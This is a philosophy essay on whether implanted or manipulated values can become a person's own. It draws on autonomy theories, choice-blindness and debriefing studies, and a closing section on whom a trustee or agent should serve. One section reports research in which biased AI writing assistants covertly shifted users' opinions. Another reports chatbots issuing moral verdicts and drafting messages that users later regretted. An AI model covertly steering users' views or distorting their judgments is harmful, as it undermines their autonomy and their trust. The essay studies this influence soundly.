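Colburn counts brainwashing someone into a cult as a case in which the real explanation of her commitment is hidden from her. That is plausible if the convert would lose her faith on learning what the leaders did. But if the brainwashing was so thorough that she would keep her faith anyway, the influence need not be hidden from her, and she seems more independent than a convert who would be shocked. Colburn could still reach a different verdict, because he claims only that independence requires the absence of covert influence, not that this is enough. Something else may have undermined the independence of the convert who would keep her faith, but learning how she came to believe would not reveal it.

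## Can a person make an implanted value her own after learning of it?

Suppose the dean retires, feels guilty and tells Beth that he hired brainwashers to give her Ann's devotion to philosophy. Beth is furious with him, but she goes back to the office the next morning because philosophy still seems to her the best way to spend the day. She can't change how her devotion began, so it can become her own only if something other than its origin can make it so.

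Weimer borrows Mele's distinction between being autonomous in developing an attitude, in continuing to possess it, and with regard to its influence on one's behaviour. Noggle's Jack may never lose his urge to bark at neckties, but if he can keep quiet whenever he judges that best, he is autonomous with regard to the urge's influence on his behaviour. Beth's brainwashers gave her no say in developing her devotion, but she might still come to control whether she keeps it and how much of her week it takes up.

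### Deciding to keep it

Valdman (2011), in *Autonomy, History, and the Origins of Our Desires*, denies that autonomy depends on how a person acquired a desire. On his view, she makes a desire her own only by deliberating about it and deciding that it is worth maintaining and acting on. History still matters on this view, because she must at some point have engaged with the desire in the right way, but she can do so long after acquiring it.

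Beth can meet this condition. If she spends a few weekends asking whether philosophy deserves most of her life, and concludes that it does, her devotion becomes autonomous. The dean's confession may help by making her question something she had taken for granted. If Ann has never asked herself the same question, her devotion is less autonomous than the copy the brainwashers gave Beth. That is surprising, though people sometimes think that a woman who has had to defend her way of life to herself has a firmer claim to it.

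Sally's case is more troubling. On the morning she woke with a killer's values, she reflected on her desire to kill George and saw no good reason not to act on it. If that counts as engagement, the desire became her own that same morning. Valdman could answer that she checked only whether the desire fitted her values, not whether the values were worth keeping. But she had no other values left to judge them by.

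Weimer (2014), in *Autonomy and History*, objects that Valdman's account is too demanding, as are theories that require a desire to have the right origin. He thinks many autonomous desires lack a proper origin, deliberate engagement, or both. A possible example is a man who has loved the sea since his parents carried him to the beach before he could talk, and who has never deliberated about it. Few people would deny that the love is his.

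Weimer develops Mele's account to recognize several ways a desire can become a person's own. Mele's 1995 condition is already a step toward this, because it counts an attitude as compelled only if several things are true together. Beth's devotion would stop being compelled if she became able to shed it, or if she came to have other attitudes that supported it and that the brainwashers hadn't made unsheddable. Neither change requires her to deliberate. However, escaping compulsion doesn't guarantee autonomy.

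### Alice's addiction

Choosing to acquire a desire doesn't guarantee autonomy in having it later, either. Alice, the addiction specialist who chose to become dependent on heroin, now judges that she should get rid of her desire for it but can't. Mele argues that if she governed herself in having the desire, she would be rid of it.

In 1993 he proposed a condition on continued possession to cover such cases. Someone who has a desire throughout a period possesses it autonomously during that period only if one of these is true:

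1. She is capable of shedding the desire during the period.
2. She is incapable of shedding it, but she doesn't rationally judge it best to shed it.

Alice meets neither condition. Luther, who couldn't give up his protest but saw no reason to, meets the second. Mele left the second condition out of his 1995 theory, and Weimer points out that the theory therefore can't explain what is wrong in Alice's case. She used her own capacities to produce her desire, so it isn't compelled.

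Someone who keeps an implanted value can easily meet the 1993 condition. Even if Beth could never give up her devotion, she would pass as long as she didn't judge it best to do so. The condition doesn't require that she be able to form that judgment. Weimer shows why this matters with a second researcher, who has addicted herself to heroin. She has exceptional willpower and access to good treatment, so she could stop if she decided to. But she thinks only about her present high or her next dose. If she tried to reflect on the experiment, she would lose her concentration or irrationally conclude that she had everything under control. She therefore meets Mele's condition even though she is as stuck as Alice.

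Weimer also changes Luther's story. On the evening before Luther is due to defend himself, he receives reliable evidence that a rebellious translator inserted the passages on which his reforms depend into the Bible a generation earlier. If Luther couldn't take the evidence in, or took it in but couldn't act on his conclusion, we would begin to doubt that he held his commitment autonomously. His position is then quite close to Beth's, since each of them learns that someone tampered with the source of a conviction. (The real Luther may have been more flexible. He reportedly said that he would not retract unless Scripture or clear reason convinced him.)

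To cover these cases, Weimer borrows from Richard Arneson, who holds that an autonomous person must remain disposed to review her plan of life if disturbing evidence calls for it. Arneson lets her decide how much evidence it should take. Weimer objects that Alice might then decide to reconsider her addiction only if her husband asked her to. News that the experiment was more dangerous than she thought would tell her nothing about her husband's judgment, so it would give her no direct reason to revise that arrangement. But it would plainly give her a reason to reconsider the addiction. Weimer therefore asks whether the evidence does in fact call for review. On his revised condition, a person possesses an attitude autonomously only if both of these are true:

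1. She is disposed and able to review it rationally if disturbing or unanticipated evidence indicating the need for review becomes available.
2. She is able to shed it if the review leads her to judge rationally that this would be best.

A person can hold a value autonomously for years without thinking about it. How strong a challenge must be before she needs to review the value also depends on what she has already considered. Luther could dismiss a familiar argument for indulgences without reconsidering his view, while a less learned reformer who had never heard it might need to reconsider.

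The dean's confession is extremely disturbing and unanticipated evidence. If Beth changes the subject whenever it comes up, or can't think about it for five minutes without returning to her manuscript, she fails Weimer's condition, even if she is content. If she thinks it through and keeps her devotion, she meets the first requirement, and she doesn't have to review it again when a colleague raises the matter next year.

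It is harder to know whether she meets the second condition, which concerns what she could do if she decided against philosophy. She decided in its favour, so she never finds out. Smaller trials might give her some evidence. If she can't keep a promise to leave the office at five for a month, she probably couldn't give up her devotion to philosophy either.

Weimer presents the condition as necessary but not sufficient, and admits that a brainwashed person could meet it. In 2009 he also presumed that a person must have developed an attitude autonomously to possess it autonomously. If so, nothing Beth does after the confession can make her devotion her own. His later view that many autonomous desires lack proper origins removes that obstacle.

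### Taking responsibility

In Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, a person has to own the mechanism that leads to her action, not the value. Fischer says children normally come to own their practical reasoning through moral education.

Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, apply the theory to Mary, who has always strongly supported a woman's right to choose abortion. Without her knowledge, a surgeon implants opposition to abortion, along with higher-order desires that endorse it. The new outlook responds to reasons, so if Mary came to see good reason to support abortion, she would do so. Fischer and Ravizza judge that she isn't at first responsible for actions that result from this outlook, but that she can become responsible by taking responsibility for the implanted mechanism, which might involve finding out about the surgery and accepting her new preferences.

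Bratman doubted that agents like Mary lack anything needed for responsibility. He argued that a neurosurgeon who implanted a harmonious and reasons-responsive set of desires in someone would deserve criticism, but might still have produced a responsible agent. He added that this is easier to accept if reasons are objective and don't depend on the person's own ends, since the surgeon could then have connected her to the right reasons. Fischer and Ravizza reply that how a person comes to be connected to those reasons also matters.

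Their conditions require less of Mary than endorsement. She must recognise, on the evidence, that her choices affect others and that others may fairly hold them against her. She could accept all of this and still wish the surgeon had left her alone. Similarly, a man whose head injury has made him short-tempered may apologise for his outbursts and agree that people are entitled to be angry, yet hate what the injury did to him. So Hanna could own the reasoning that leads her to break her next promise, in the sense that matters for blame, without being autonomous in loving money.

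Learning of an implanted value can also make a person responsible for acting on it without making it her own. In another of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, scientists give Judith, who has always been peaceful, a very strong desire to be violent, and she attacks a friend who has met her for coffee. Bratman thought she was to blame, because the desire wasn't irresistible. Fischer and Ravizza find this too severe. Suppose, though, that someone tells Judith about the implant, and the next day she meets a friend for coffee without warning anyone and attacks again. She can be to blame for the second attack in the way a drunk driver is to blame for a crash, because of what she did earlier with a clear head, even if she had completely disowned the desire.

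It is less clear why Mary needs to learn anything before she can be responsible. She took responsibility for her practical reasoning as a child, and if she still acts from that mechanism, she already owns it. Fischer and Ravizza answer that reasoning from implanted inputs is a different kind of mechanism, though they admit they have no full theory of how to tell mechanisms apart. They also say that a person needn't know everything about a mechanism's causal origins, which seems to let Mary take responsibility for the new one just by noticing how people react to what she now says.

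A later concession makes this problem worse. Mele had objected that Phil, the philosopher who denies that anyone is a fair target for resentment, still seems responsible for his good deeds. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* (2006), Fischer replies that he is willing to drop the requirement that a person see herself as a fair target. She would then need only to see, on the evidence, that her choices have effects. Mary could meet that requirement the day after surgery, if she wrote to a newspaper and the editor replied. The concession accommodates Phil but gives up much of what separated Fischer and Ravizza's verdict on Mary from Frankfurt's.

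### When the acceptance is implanted too

Fischer also used mechanism ownership to explain why Professor Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists press the button that makes him selfish. Pereboom objects that the neuroscientists could also directly cause the states that satisfy the ownership conditions. If a second button made Plum accept responsibility, he would not really have come to own his agency.

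The requirement that a person base her view of herself on the evidence rules out the crudest manipulation, in which pressing a button gives her the belief directly. But the manipulators could change how she weighs evidence, so that she hears the truth, considers it and accepts what they want her to accept. The difficulty arises for autonomy as well as responsibility, since Beth may meet Valdman's condition for autonomy only because the brainwashers taught her to rank philosophy first.

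Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, concludes from the same difficulty with higher-order desires that an autonomous person must already have authentic values, which by definition have a history free of coercion and manipulation. Taken strictly, this means that Beth's implanted devotion to philosophy can never become authentic. At most, she could form a new devotion to it based on her older values.

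Beth may still have some of her older values. The brainwashers eradicated the values that competed with philosophy, and they had no need to change her honesty, her dislike of letting friends down or her taste for a good argument. If she judges her devotion to philosophy by these older values and still approves of it, her approval doesn't come only from the implanted values. But because the brainwashers removed the values likely to count against that devotion, her approval is weaker evidence than it seems. Sally is worse off, since the psychologists left her no values that conflict with murder.

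The ability to drop the value would also help Beth make it her own, since keeping it would then be partly up to her. But the ability matters little if nothing could move her to use it. Mabel, for example, can undo any manipulation but may not want to. Beth needs some influence that didn't come from the brainwashers and that could lead her to reject the value.

A person can make an implanted value her own over time if she has new experiences. She can't if, for example, a dean who had her brainwashed to be interested in philosophy sends the brainwashers back whenever her interest flags.

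Other people may provide it sooner. A friend who knew Beth before can remind her why she used to go home at five and raise objections that wouldn't occur to her now. Beth could also adopt a version of Alice's arrangement and promise to think again whenever this friend asks her to. She would need to review the arrangement if the friend turned out to be biased against philosophy or to want to recruit her to another department. The friend can only offer considerations, and Beth still has to judge them. If the friend had her brainwashed again to restore the old values, Beth would have no more say than she did the first time.

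For autonomy, it seems enough that the people who implanted the value did not also fix the outcome of her review. Requiring that nothing from outside had shaped the values by which she judges would be too demanding, since nobody could meet that requirement. Pereboom concludes from a similar requirement that nobody deserves blame.

### Beth after a day and after ten years

The day after the confession, Beth knows that brainwashers implanted her devotion and that colleagues resent some of what it has led her to do. If she accepts that they may hold her to account for how she treats them from now on, she meets Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, and it seems fair to blame her if she misses a student's defence that afternoon to finish a paper. Her acceptance doesn't make her responsible for what she did before anyone told her.

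Beth's autonomy is more doubtful. She may have thought about it all night and decided that philosophy was worth it, and Valdman may have to count that as making the devotion hers. But she has reviewed it only once, using a ranking that the brainwashers gave her, and she has experienced no other life since they changed her. Nobody, including Beth, knows whether she could stop. Her interest in philosophy has a better claim to be hers. She was a philosopher before the dean interfered and presumably cared about the subject then, so Mele's clause about supporting attitudes may cover that interest. It doesn't cover putting philosophy above everything else, because she had thought about that for years and rejected it.

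Ten years later, much depends on what she did with the time. Suppose that in the first winter she took a term's leave, travelled with her sister, enjoyed it and still missed the seminar room. When her father fell ill, she found that she could shut her office for three months. A friend persuaded her to stop working on Sundays. She has former students she is fond of and a book she is proud of, and after all this she still wants to give philosophy most of her time. She has reviewed her devotion to philosophy by standards that came partly from her own experience, and she has good evidence that she could have cut it back further. She meets Valdman's and Weimer's conditions, and her devotion isn't compelled under Mele's.

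Her pride in the book isn't tainted merely because she would never have written it without the brainwashing, as a critic could claim. Many attachments depend on an earlier wrong and are still a person's own. A woman who was kidnapped and taken abroad as a child may grow up there, escape and marry a man she would otherwise never have met, and her love for him is no less hers.

Suppose instead that Beth has worked twelve hours a day throughout the ten years. She stopped seeing the friend who kept asking about the dean, and when anyone else mentions him she says she settled all that long ago. She never actually thought about it for more than a few minutes. Weimer lets a person dismiss evidence that she has already taken into account, but this Beth hasn't taken it into account, and ten more years of living this way would not change that. She is still to blame for the funerals and birthdays she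 missed, since she has known for a decade how the devotion hurts other people and has kept acting on it. But she is no more autonomous in having the devotion than she was on the morning after the confession.

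## What do people do when they learn that a taste or attitude was put there?

Philosophers have to imagine how Beth would take the dean's confession, because no study has implanted a whole set of values in anyone, and an ethics board would be unlikely to approve one. Researchers have changed smaller things, such as a patient's taste in music, answers to a political survey, students' opinions of their own ability, and views on the death penalty. These studies mostly track whether an attitude lasts. They don't measure whether anyone deserves blame for acting on it, and they bear on autonomy only if one adds a theory of what autonomy requires. Some also can't show how people respond to learning what was done to them, because the researchers told participants only after taking the last measurement.

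### Mr. B. and Johnny Cash

In the real case most like Hanna's, the patient gained a love of music rather than losing one. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a man, called Mr. B., who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In December 2006 surgeons implanted electrodes to stimulate his nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that helps to process reward. With behavioural therapy added, his score on a standard symptom scale fell within about six months from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident, and began to call himself "Mr. B. II".

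Music had never mattered much to him. For decades he had liked Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio and found it deeply moving. He bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years listened to almost nothing else. While the songs played, he walked up and down the room and felt like the hero of a film. But when the stimulators ran down or were accidentally switched off, he ignored Johnny Cash and played his old favourites again.

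Mr. B. had agreed to the surgery, knew the device was there, and remarked himself that Johnny Cash seemed to go together with the stimulation. He still enjoyed the songs. That is what one would expect if his taste, like the diner's thirst, contains no belief that could lose its support. He can enjoy "Ring of Fire" without thinking it a better song than anything by the Stones.

This patient's case differs from Hanna's because nobody intended him to like Johnny Cash. He consented to treatment for his disorder, and the taste was a side effect, so his case is closer to Natalie's after the storm.

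It is hard to say whether the taste is Mr. B.'s own. It lasted for years, which counts in its favour if owning a taste means having it stably enough for it to be characteristic of him. But it goes away when the battery runs out. Ordinary tastes can depend on the state of the body too. People sometimes lose their appetite for coffee during an illness, and we don't usually conclude that the taste wasn't theirs. It would help to know what Mr. B. thinks of each taste while he has the other. Mantione and colleagues report that he goes back to the old records when the device is off, but not whether he then misses Johnny Cash or wants the device on again for the music.

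The case report considers whether the patient had just exchanged one compulsion for another. It rejects the idea because he enjoys listening, feels no anxiety beforehand, and isn't distressed when he goes without. It also suggests that the stimulation may have changed his taste by making him more confident, since the image he forms while listening suits "Mr. B. II". If so, the taste grew out of the rest of his changed personality, much as tastes ordinarily do. A single case isn't enough to settle which explanation is right. The evidence that his taste follows the current comes from accidental interruptions, and nobody tested this by switching the device on and off without his knowing.

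### Defending an answer one never gave

Mr. B. knew about the electrodes from the start, but people in choice-blindness experiments accept a secretly altered choice as their own. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate twelve moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One group rated general principles, and the other rated statements about current issues, such as whether states ought to forbid large-scale surveillance of e-mail to combat crime and terrorism.

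When participants turned back to the first page, a slip of paper carrying some of the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, leaving the opposite statements in view. "Forbidden" had become "permitted", but the participant's rating was unchanged. The experimenter then asked each participant to read three answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three now expressed the reverse of what the participant had meant.

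Participants corrected a little under half of the reversed answers, usually thinking that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. They accepted the rest, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. People with strong feelings missed fewer reversals, but they still missed almost a third even when their original rating was at the very end of the scale. Three raters who didn't know the original answers then judged transcripts of the explanations. All three agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original opinion at least once.

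At the end, the experimenters showed everyone how the slip worked and asked whether they had suspected anything, but didn't ask for the ratings again. So the experiment doesn't show what someone who had just made a good case for surveillance thought about it after seeing the trick. Hall and colleagues suggest that, without the debriefing, the new opinions might have become a lasting part of people's ideology.

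Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested that suggestion at Lund University with 140 people in one experiment and 232 in another. Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with twelve political proposals, such as free homework help for all elementary school pupils. The software then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale's midline. An experimenter went over four answers with each participant, including the two false ones. Half the participants only confirmed where their answer stood, and the other half also explained their reasons. Everyone rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and again after about a week.

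Participants accepted about half of the false answers. The table gives the share of later ratings that fell on the opposite side of the midline from the participant's original answer.

| When participants rated again | False answer accepted | False answer corrected | Answer never altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, minutes later | 73% | 10% | 11% |
| First experiment, a week later | 41% | 10% | 12% |
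| Second experiment, minutes later | 67% | 6% | 13% |
| Second experiment, a week later | 47% | 8% | 17% |

The first column may overstate the effect a little, because participants who accepted a false answer had been less confident of their original one. Comparing all the altered answers, corrected or not, with the untouched ones is fairer, since the software picked at random which to alter. In the first experiment, the alteration moved ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale after a few minutes and about 5 after a week. In the second, it moved them by about 12 and 7. These are real changes from a very small intervention, but they are much smaller than a conversion, and they were fading.

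Giving reasons for a false answer increased its effect. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who only confirmed it had moved about 20 points a few minutes later, and those who also explained it had moved about 30. How long they talked didn't matter.

Strandberg and colleagues told participants about the alteration only after the last rating, so they too measured attitudes only before participants learned the source. The researchers gave participants one false piece of information about their own past, and participants then reasoned quite competently from it, whereas Hanna's neuroscientists bypassed her judgment. A woman who came to favour free homework help may have told the experimenter that some parents can't help with algebra. When she learns about the alteration, she can no longer think she has always held this view, but the reason she gave for it is still true.

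A false belief about one's past can also produce a taste. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill in childhood. A significant minority came to believe it after first denying it, and the researchers tracked the effects on their behaviour for up to four months. Their dislike fitted the past they believed they had, whereas Hanna's value doesn't fit the past she correctly remembers. Someone who dislikes egg salad only because of such a false belief loses her reason for the dislike when she learns the truth, though the smell may still put her off.

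### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Psychologists who deceive participants usually rely on a debriefing to undo the harm. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested whether it does. In two experiments, with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates in total, they gave participants an unfamiliar task of telling things apart and told them that they had succeeded or failed. The researchers had chosen this feedback at random beforehand, and they later explained this thoroughly to the participants.

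The participants' first impressions of their performance and ability persisted to a substantial degree after the debriefing. In the second experiment, other students watched the session and overheard the debriefing, and their impressions of the participants also persisted.

Ross and colleagues also tried a stronger remedy than the "outcome" debriefing, in which they told participants only that the result was false. In a "process" debriefing, they also discussed how first impressions can outlast the evidence for them. The process debriefing was generally enough to remove participants' mistaken beliefs about themselves.

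Nobody would say that a student who went on believing she was bad at the task had made that belief her own in a way that deserves respect. The researchers had induced a mistake in her, and it outlasted their honest correction. So if an attitude survives disclosure, that is only weak evidence that the person owns it. The process debriefing worked, which also suggests that the first disclosure was too weak. However, a belief about one's ability can be plainly false, and the researchers could say so. They couldn't have corrected Hanna in the same way by telling her that money isn't worth living for.

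Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, studied how explaining a belief affects whether people keep it after the evidence for it is discredited. Participants read two case studies suggesting that risk-takers make either better or worse firefighters. Some wrote an explanation of the connection. The researchers then revealed that the case studies were fictitious and asked participants what they believed about the connection.

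Writing an explanation could protect a belief. A participant who has worked out that hesitant firefighters arrive too late has an argument that doesn't depend on the case studies, so she keeps it when she learns that they were invented. This is good in one respect, since she now believes something for a reason. But she looked for reasons on only one side because the invented cases pointed her there. If she had read the other pair of cases, she would have thought of reckless firefighters falling through roofs. Learning that the cases were invented discredits her original evidence but leaves her with the one-sided set of arguments that grew from it. The woman with views on homework help is in the same position.

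### Writing with a biased assistant

Some recent studies tell participants about the influence before measuring their attitudes for the last time. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 2,582 people. Participants wrote about a public issue while an AI writing assistant, which the researchers had set to favour one side, suggested how to continue their sentences. The issues included standardized testing, the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

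In a survey after the writing, participants' attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position, and most were unaware of the suggestions' effect. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a news aggregator's digest, puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. That figure is second-hand, so the direction of the effect is safer to rely on than its exact size.

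The researchers also told some participants about the assistant's bias, either before or after they wrote. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that neither approach prevented the shift in their attitudes. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Williams-Ceci says this surprised the team, because warnings and debriefings have given people some protection against misinformation in other research.

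Of these experiments, this one comes closest to telling Hanna the truth and then asking what she wants, but it is still not very close. A participant can fully accept that the assistant leans one way without suspecting that her own view of the death penalty changed that afternoon. Most participants found the suggestions reasonable, so they may have thought the notice concerned other, more gullible people. In terms of Colburn's idea of covert influence, the notice revealed the bias, but a participant could still be unaware of why she now held her opinion.

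The team thinks the effect arose partly because participants had, in a sense, written the biased views themselves. Suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. Similarly, in the Lund experiments, people who explained a false answer shifted their opinions more than those who only confirmed it. Readers can reject a stranger's argument as someone else's, but they are less likely to be on guard against a sentence they have just typed.

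An earlier related experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), concerned opinions about social media. The researchers later invited participants to a short debriefing that explained the design and findings and linked to a nonpartisan overview of the arguments. The 1,469 people who completed it took a median of 109 seconds, and 839 left comments. The researchers thought the shift in opinion was probably temporary and no greater than advertising ordinarily causes, but they could not confirm this from the debriefing, which collected comments but no new ratings.

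### Regretting a chatbot's words

Outside the laboratory, people take advice from AI systems knowing where it comes from. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. They looked for signs that a conversation might lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not authentically hers, or act against her values.

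In the 7,883 conversations where the researchers saw a moderate or severe risk to the user's own value judgments, users nearly always asked the chatbot for a moral verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and they rarely pushed back. Typically the chatbot judged somebody in the user's life, for instance by calling a partner manipulative.

The researchers found clear regret in a different group, users who had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached. There were about 50 such instances, and the users often regretted sending the messages straight away, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". About one conversation in 5,500 showed signs that a user had acted against their own values in this way, and about one in 2,100 showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. Most users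 in the second group went on believing, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result of their beliefs.

The regret is about words and actions. These users had let the chatbot speak for them, and they found that it hadn't spoken as they would have. They don't report having acquired a value from the chatbot and later disowned it. Nor did they learn anything new about the source, since they had asked for the message themselves. What they learned was how it felt to have sent it, and often how the other person reacted, because many of these messages led to rejection or a worse quarrel. A user whose drafted apology had won her boyfriend back might not have complained that it wasn't her. (That she knew what she was sending also means that the episode gives her little excuse if the message was cruel.)

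Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user's value judgments had demonstrably been distorted, but they warn against reading much into this. Their method counts an action or judgment as distorted when the user shows some recognition of the distortion within the same conversation, for example by expressing regret. But people can lose touch with their values for years without noticing. The method therefore can't estimate how often people who adopt a chatbot's values later reject them. In the data, a user who adopted the chatbot's view of her partner and was content with it would look the same as one who had thought the matter through and agreed.

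Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe risks of this kind more favourably than average. They may have wanted to defer to someone, or may just have enjoyed being told they were right. Either way, their approval at the time is poor evidence that they would approve later.

### Has the attitude become theirs, or was the news too weak?

A person who keeps an attitude after learning that it was implanted can be interpreted in two opposite ways. She may have considered its origin and decided to keep it, which would make it hers in the sense that matters for autonomy. Or learning its origin may not have affected whatever was sustaining the attitude.

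The evidence so far leans towards the second reading. Beliefs about ability survived a bare correction but mostly gave way when Ross and colleagues explained why such beliefs persist. The notices in the writing-assistant experiments were general, and participants had no record of their earlier opinion to compare with the new one. Neither result suggests that people had reviewed an attitude and decided to keep it. Still, the first reading may be true of some participants. Someone whose assistant led her to consider wrongful executions for the first time may now oppose the death penalty for a good reason, and if she learned of the assistant's influence, she could reasonably be grateful for it. An average shift on a five-point scale does not distinguish her from people who merely drifted.

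An experiment could separate the two readings by varying how much people learn. Researchers would reverse answers on a tablet, as the Lund team did, and randomly assign participants to four groups. One group would be told nothing, and another would get a general warning. A third would see their original answers beside the false ones, and a fourth would see both answers and also learn that arguing for a false answer tends to entrench it. A month later, all four groups would rate the proposals again, along with people whose answers were never reversed.

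If disclosure is merely weak, the shift in attitude should shrink as the disclosure becomes more specific, and shrink most in people who can explain afterwards what the researchers did to them. If some people have made the attitude their own, part of the shift should remain even in the fourth group. Those people should be able to say, correctly, that the tablet changed their attitude and that they stand by the new one.

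The researchers would further have to ask whether the person wants the attitude, apart from whether she still has it. Like Noggle's Jack with his urge to bark, a participant might say that she trusts her first answer more while her ratings stay where the trick left them. It would be a mistake to count her as having adopted the view. They would also need to ask how the attitude stands up to a fair challenge, such as the best arguments for her original opinion. Weimer's condition for autonomy requires that she could review the attitude and shed it, and a rating scale alone can't show that.

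A comparison group would help with the challenge. Researchers could openly argue some people into the same opinion until they had moved as far as the people with the false answers, and then give both groups the opposing case. People also give up opinions they acquired openly, so the attitude from the tablet would only have to be about as firm, and as responsive to good arguments, as an opinion that nobody planted.

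Some results would remain ambiguous. A participant angry about the trick might move back past her original answer to spite the researchers, which would show that she resents being fooled but not what she thinks about homework. Another might say whatever she thinks the researchers want to hear. Ratings collected months later by someone with no visible connection to the experiment would reduce both problems.

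Even a clear result would apply only to one altered opinion in a mind that the researchers had otherwise left alone. Their participants could judge the new view of homework by everything else they cared about, including their children, their taxes and their memories of school. Sally at noon had only a killer's values by which to judge her wish to kill George. So even if people came to stand by an altered survey answer, that wouldn't show that her approval made the wish her own.

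## Which values should someone acting for the person serve?

It can take years to find out whether a person has made an implanted value her own. In the meantime, a trustee looks after her money, a doctor treats her, and an AI system may run her diary and answer her letters. Each has to decide which of her values to serve.

Suppose Beth and Sally each chose the same lawyer, Ruth, to manage a trust for their benefit, long before anyone tampered with them. Ruth now has proof of what the brainwashers did to Beth and what the psychologists did to Sally. A week after the brainwashing, Beth asks Ruth to sell the lakeside cottage where she and her sister spend every August. She wants to use the money to hire research assistants and work through the summer. Sally, who woke this morning with a killer's values, asks for money to buy a rifle. She also wants to cancel the monthly gift she has made for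 years to a homeless shelter.

Ruth could adopt any of four policies:

1. Serve the client's present values.
2. Serve the values she had before the implantation.
3. Serve the values she would keep after learning the truth.
4. Do only what the earlier woman and the present one would both want, and tell her what happened.

The rifle is the easy case. Ruth must not help a client commit murder, even one who has wanted to kill people all her life, and the reason is to protect George's life, not to serve Sally's good. The gift to the shelter is a better test of the policies because the money is Sally's to give or keep.

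### Her present values

Trustees and doctors normally go by what the client wants now. But if Ruth always does this, anyone who can change Beth's values can direct what Ruth does. Beth would lose her cottage because the dean wanted her at her desk in August, and the shelter would lose its gift because some psychologists wanted George dead.

Ruth might still defer to Beth if getting what Beth now wants is good for her, as it is on a theory that equates a person's good with getting what she wants. But the philosopher L. W. Sumner thinks that being satisfied with one's life makes it go well only if the satisfaction is informed and autonomous. In the first week Beth's satisfaction is neither, because she knows nothing about the brainwashers and they supplied the standards by which she is satisfied. Richard Arneson has defended a theory on which some things are good for people whatever they want.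 On that theory, Ruth would have to ask whether assistants and a summer of philosophy are worth more than August with a sister, and how Beth came to prefer philosophy would matter much less.

Sumner's condition seems too strong if it implies that Beth gains nothing from what she now enjoys. Ruth could then have her locked out of her office without making her worse off, yet Beth would be miserable. The condition is more convincing as a warning about evidence. Usually, if a client wants something, that is a good sign it will suit her, because she has had years to find out what does. Beth's new ranking doesn't come from anything she found out, so Ruth has less reason to trust it as a guide to what will suit her.

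A related question is whether Beth's consent still counts. Suppose she asks her doctor for stimulants, which carry some risk to her heart, so that she can work later. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses this kind of problem in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog. In one of his examples, you offer a visitor an ornament because you always put other people first, and you do that because your family punished you whenever you wanted something for yourself. The preference is real, and you endorse it when you think about it. Pettigrew still thinks it would be wrong for the visitor to take the ornament, though less wrong than if you had never offered it.

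For Pettigrew, whether outside influence is objectionable depends on how much room a person had to make up her own mind and what ideas she had to work with. Threats leave her little room. Someone who grows up hearing only that unproductive lives are worthless has some room, but no other ideas to work with. He contrasts both with Holt, who never wanted children and has one only because of unjust pressure from a partner and society. Raising the child makes Holt attend closely to what parenthood involves, and games that once seemed dull come to seem like a way of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew counts the consent as fully effective.

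He mentions that involuntary hypnosis would thwart a person's agency entirely. Beth's brainwashing is very similar, so her request probably doesn't release the doctor from the duty not to endanger her heart. That doesn't mean the doctor may do what the earlier Beth would have wanted. Her weak consent to the stimulants isn't consent to having her old values restored, and a doctor who restored them without asking would be treating her as the dean did.

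If Beth took a term's leave, shut her office when her father was ill and came back by choice, then ten years later she is in a position like Holt's, and Ruth should sell the cottage if Beth asks. Pettigrew's point about attention helps Beth less if she worked twelve hours a day throughout and never reviewed anything. She has given philosophy plenty of attention, but her new ranking had determined in advance that philosophy would come first, whereas Holt came to parenthood unwilling and could have gone on finding it dull.

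### Her earlier values

If Ruth serves the values her clients had before, the shelter keeps its gift and the cottage stays in the family. There is a good argument for doing this in the first week. The earlier Beth and Sally chose Ruth and paid into the trusts, and a trustee who dropped their wishes because of a crime against them would let the criminals benefit from it.

The policy gets worse every year. After ten years, Ruth would still be protecting August for Beth, who has long since tested her devotion to philosophy and kept it. Ruth would also have to guard the new mother's career against the son she now loves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) contains a general version of this objection, that holding people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often change. Even without the brainwashing, Beth's values would have changed somewhat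 in ten years.

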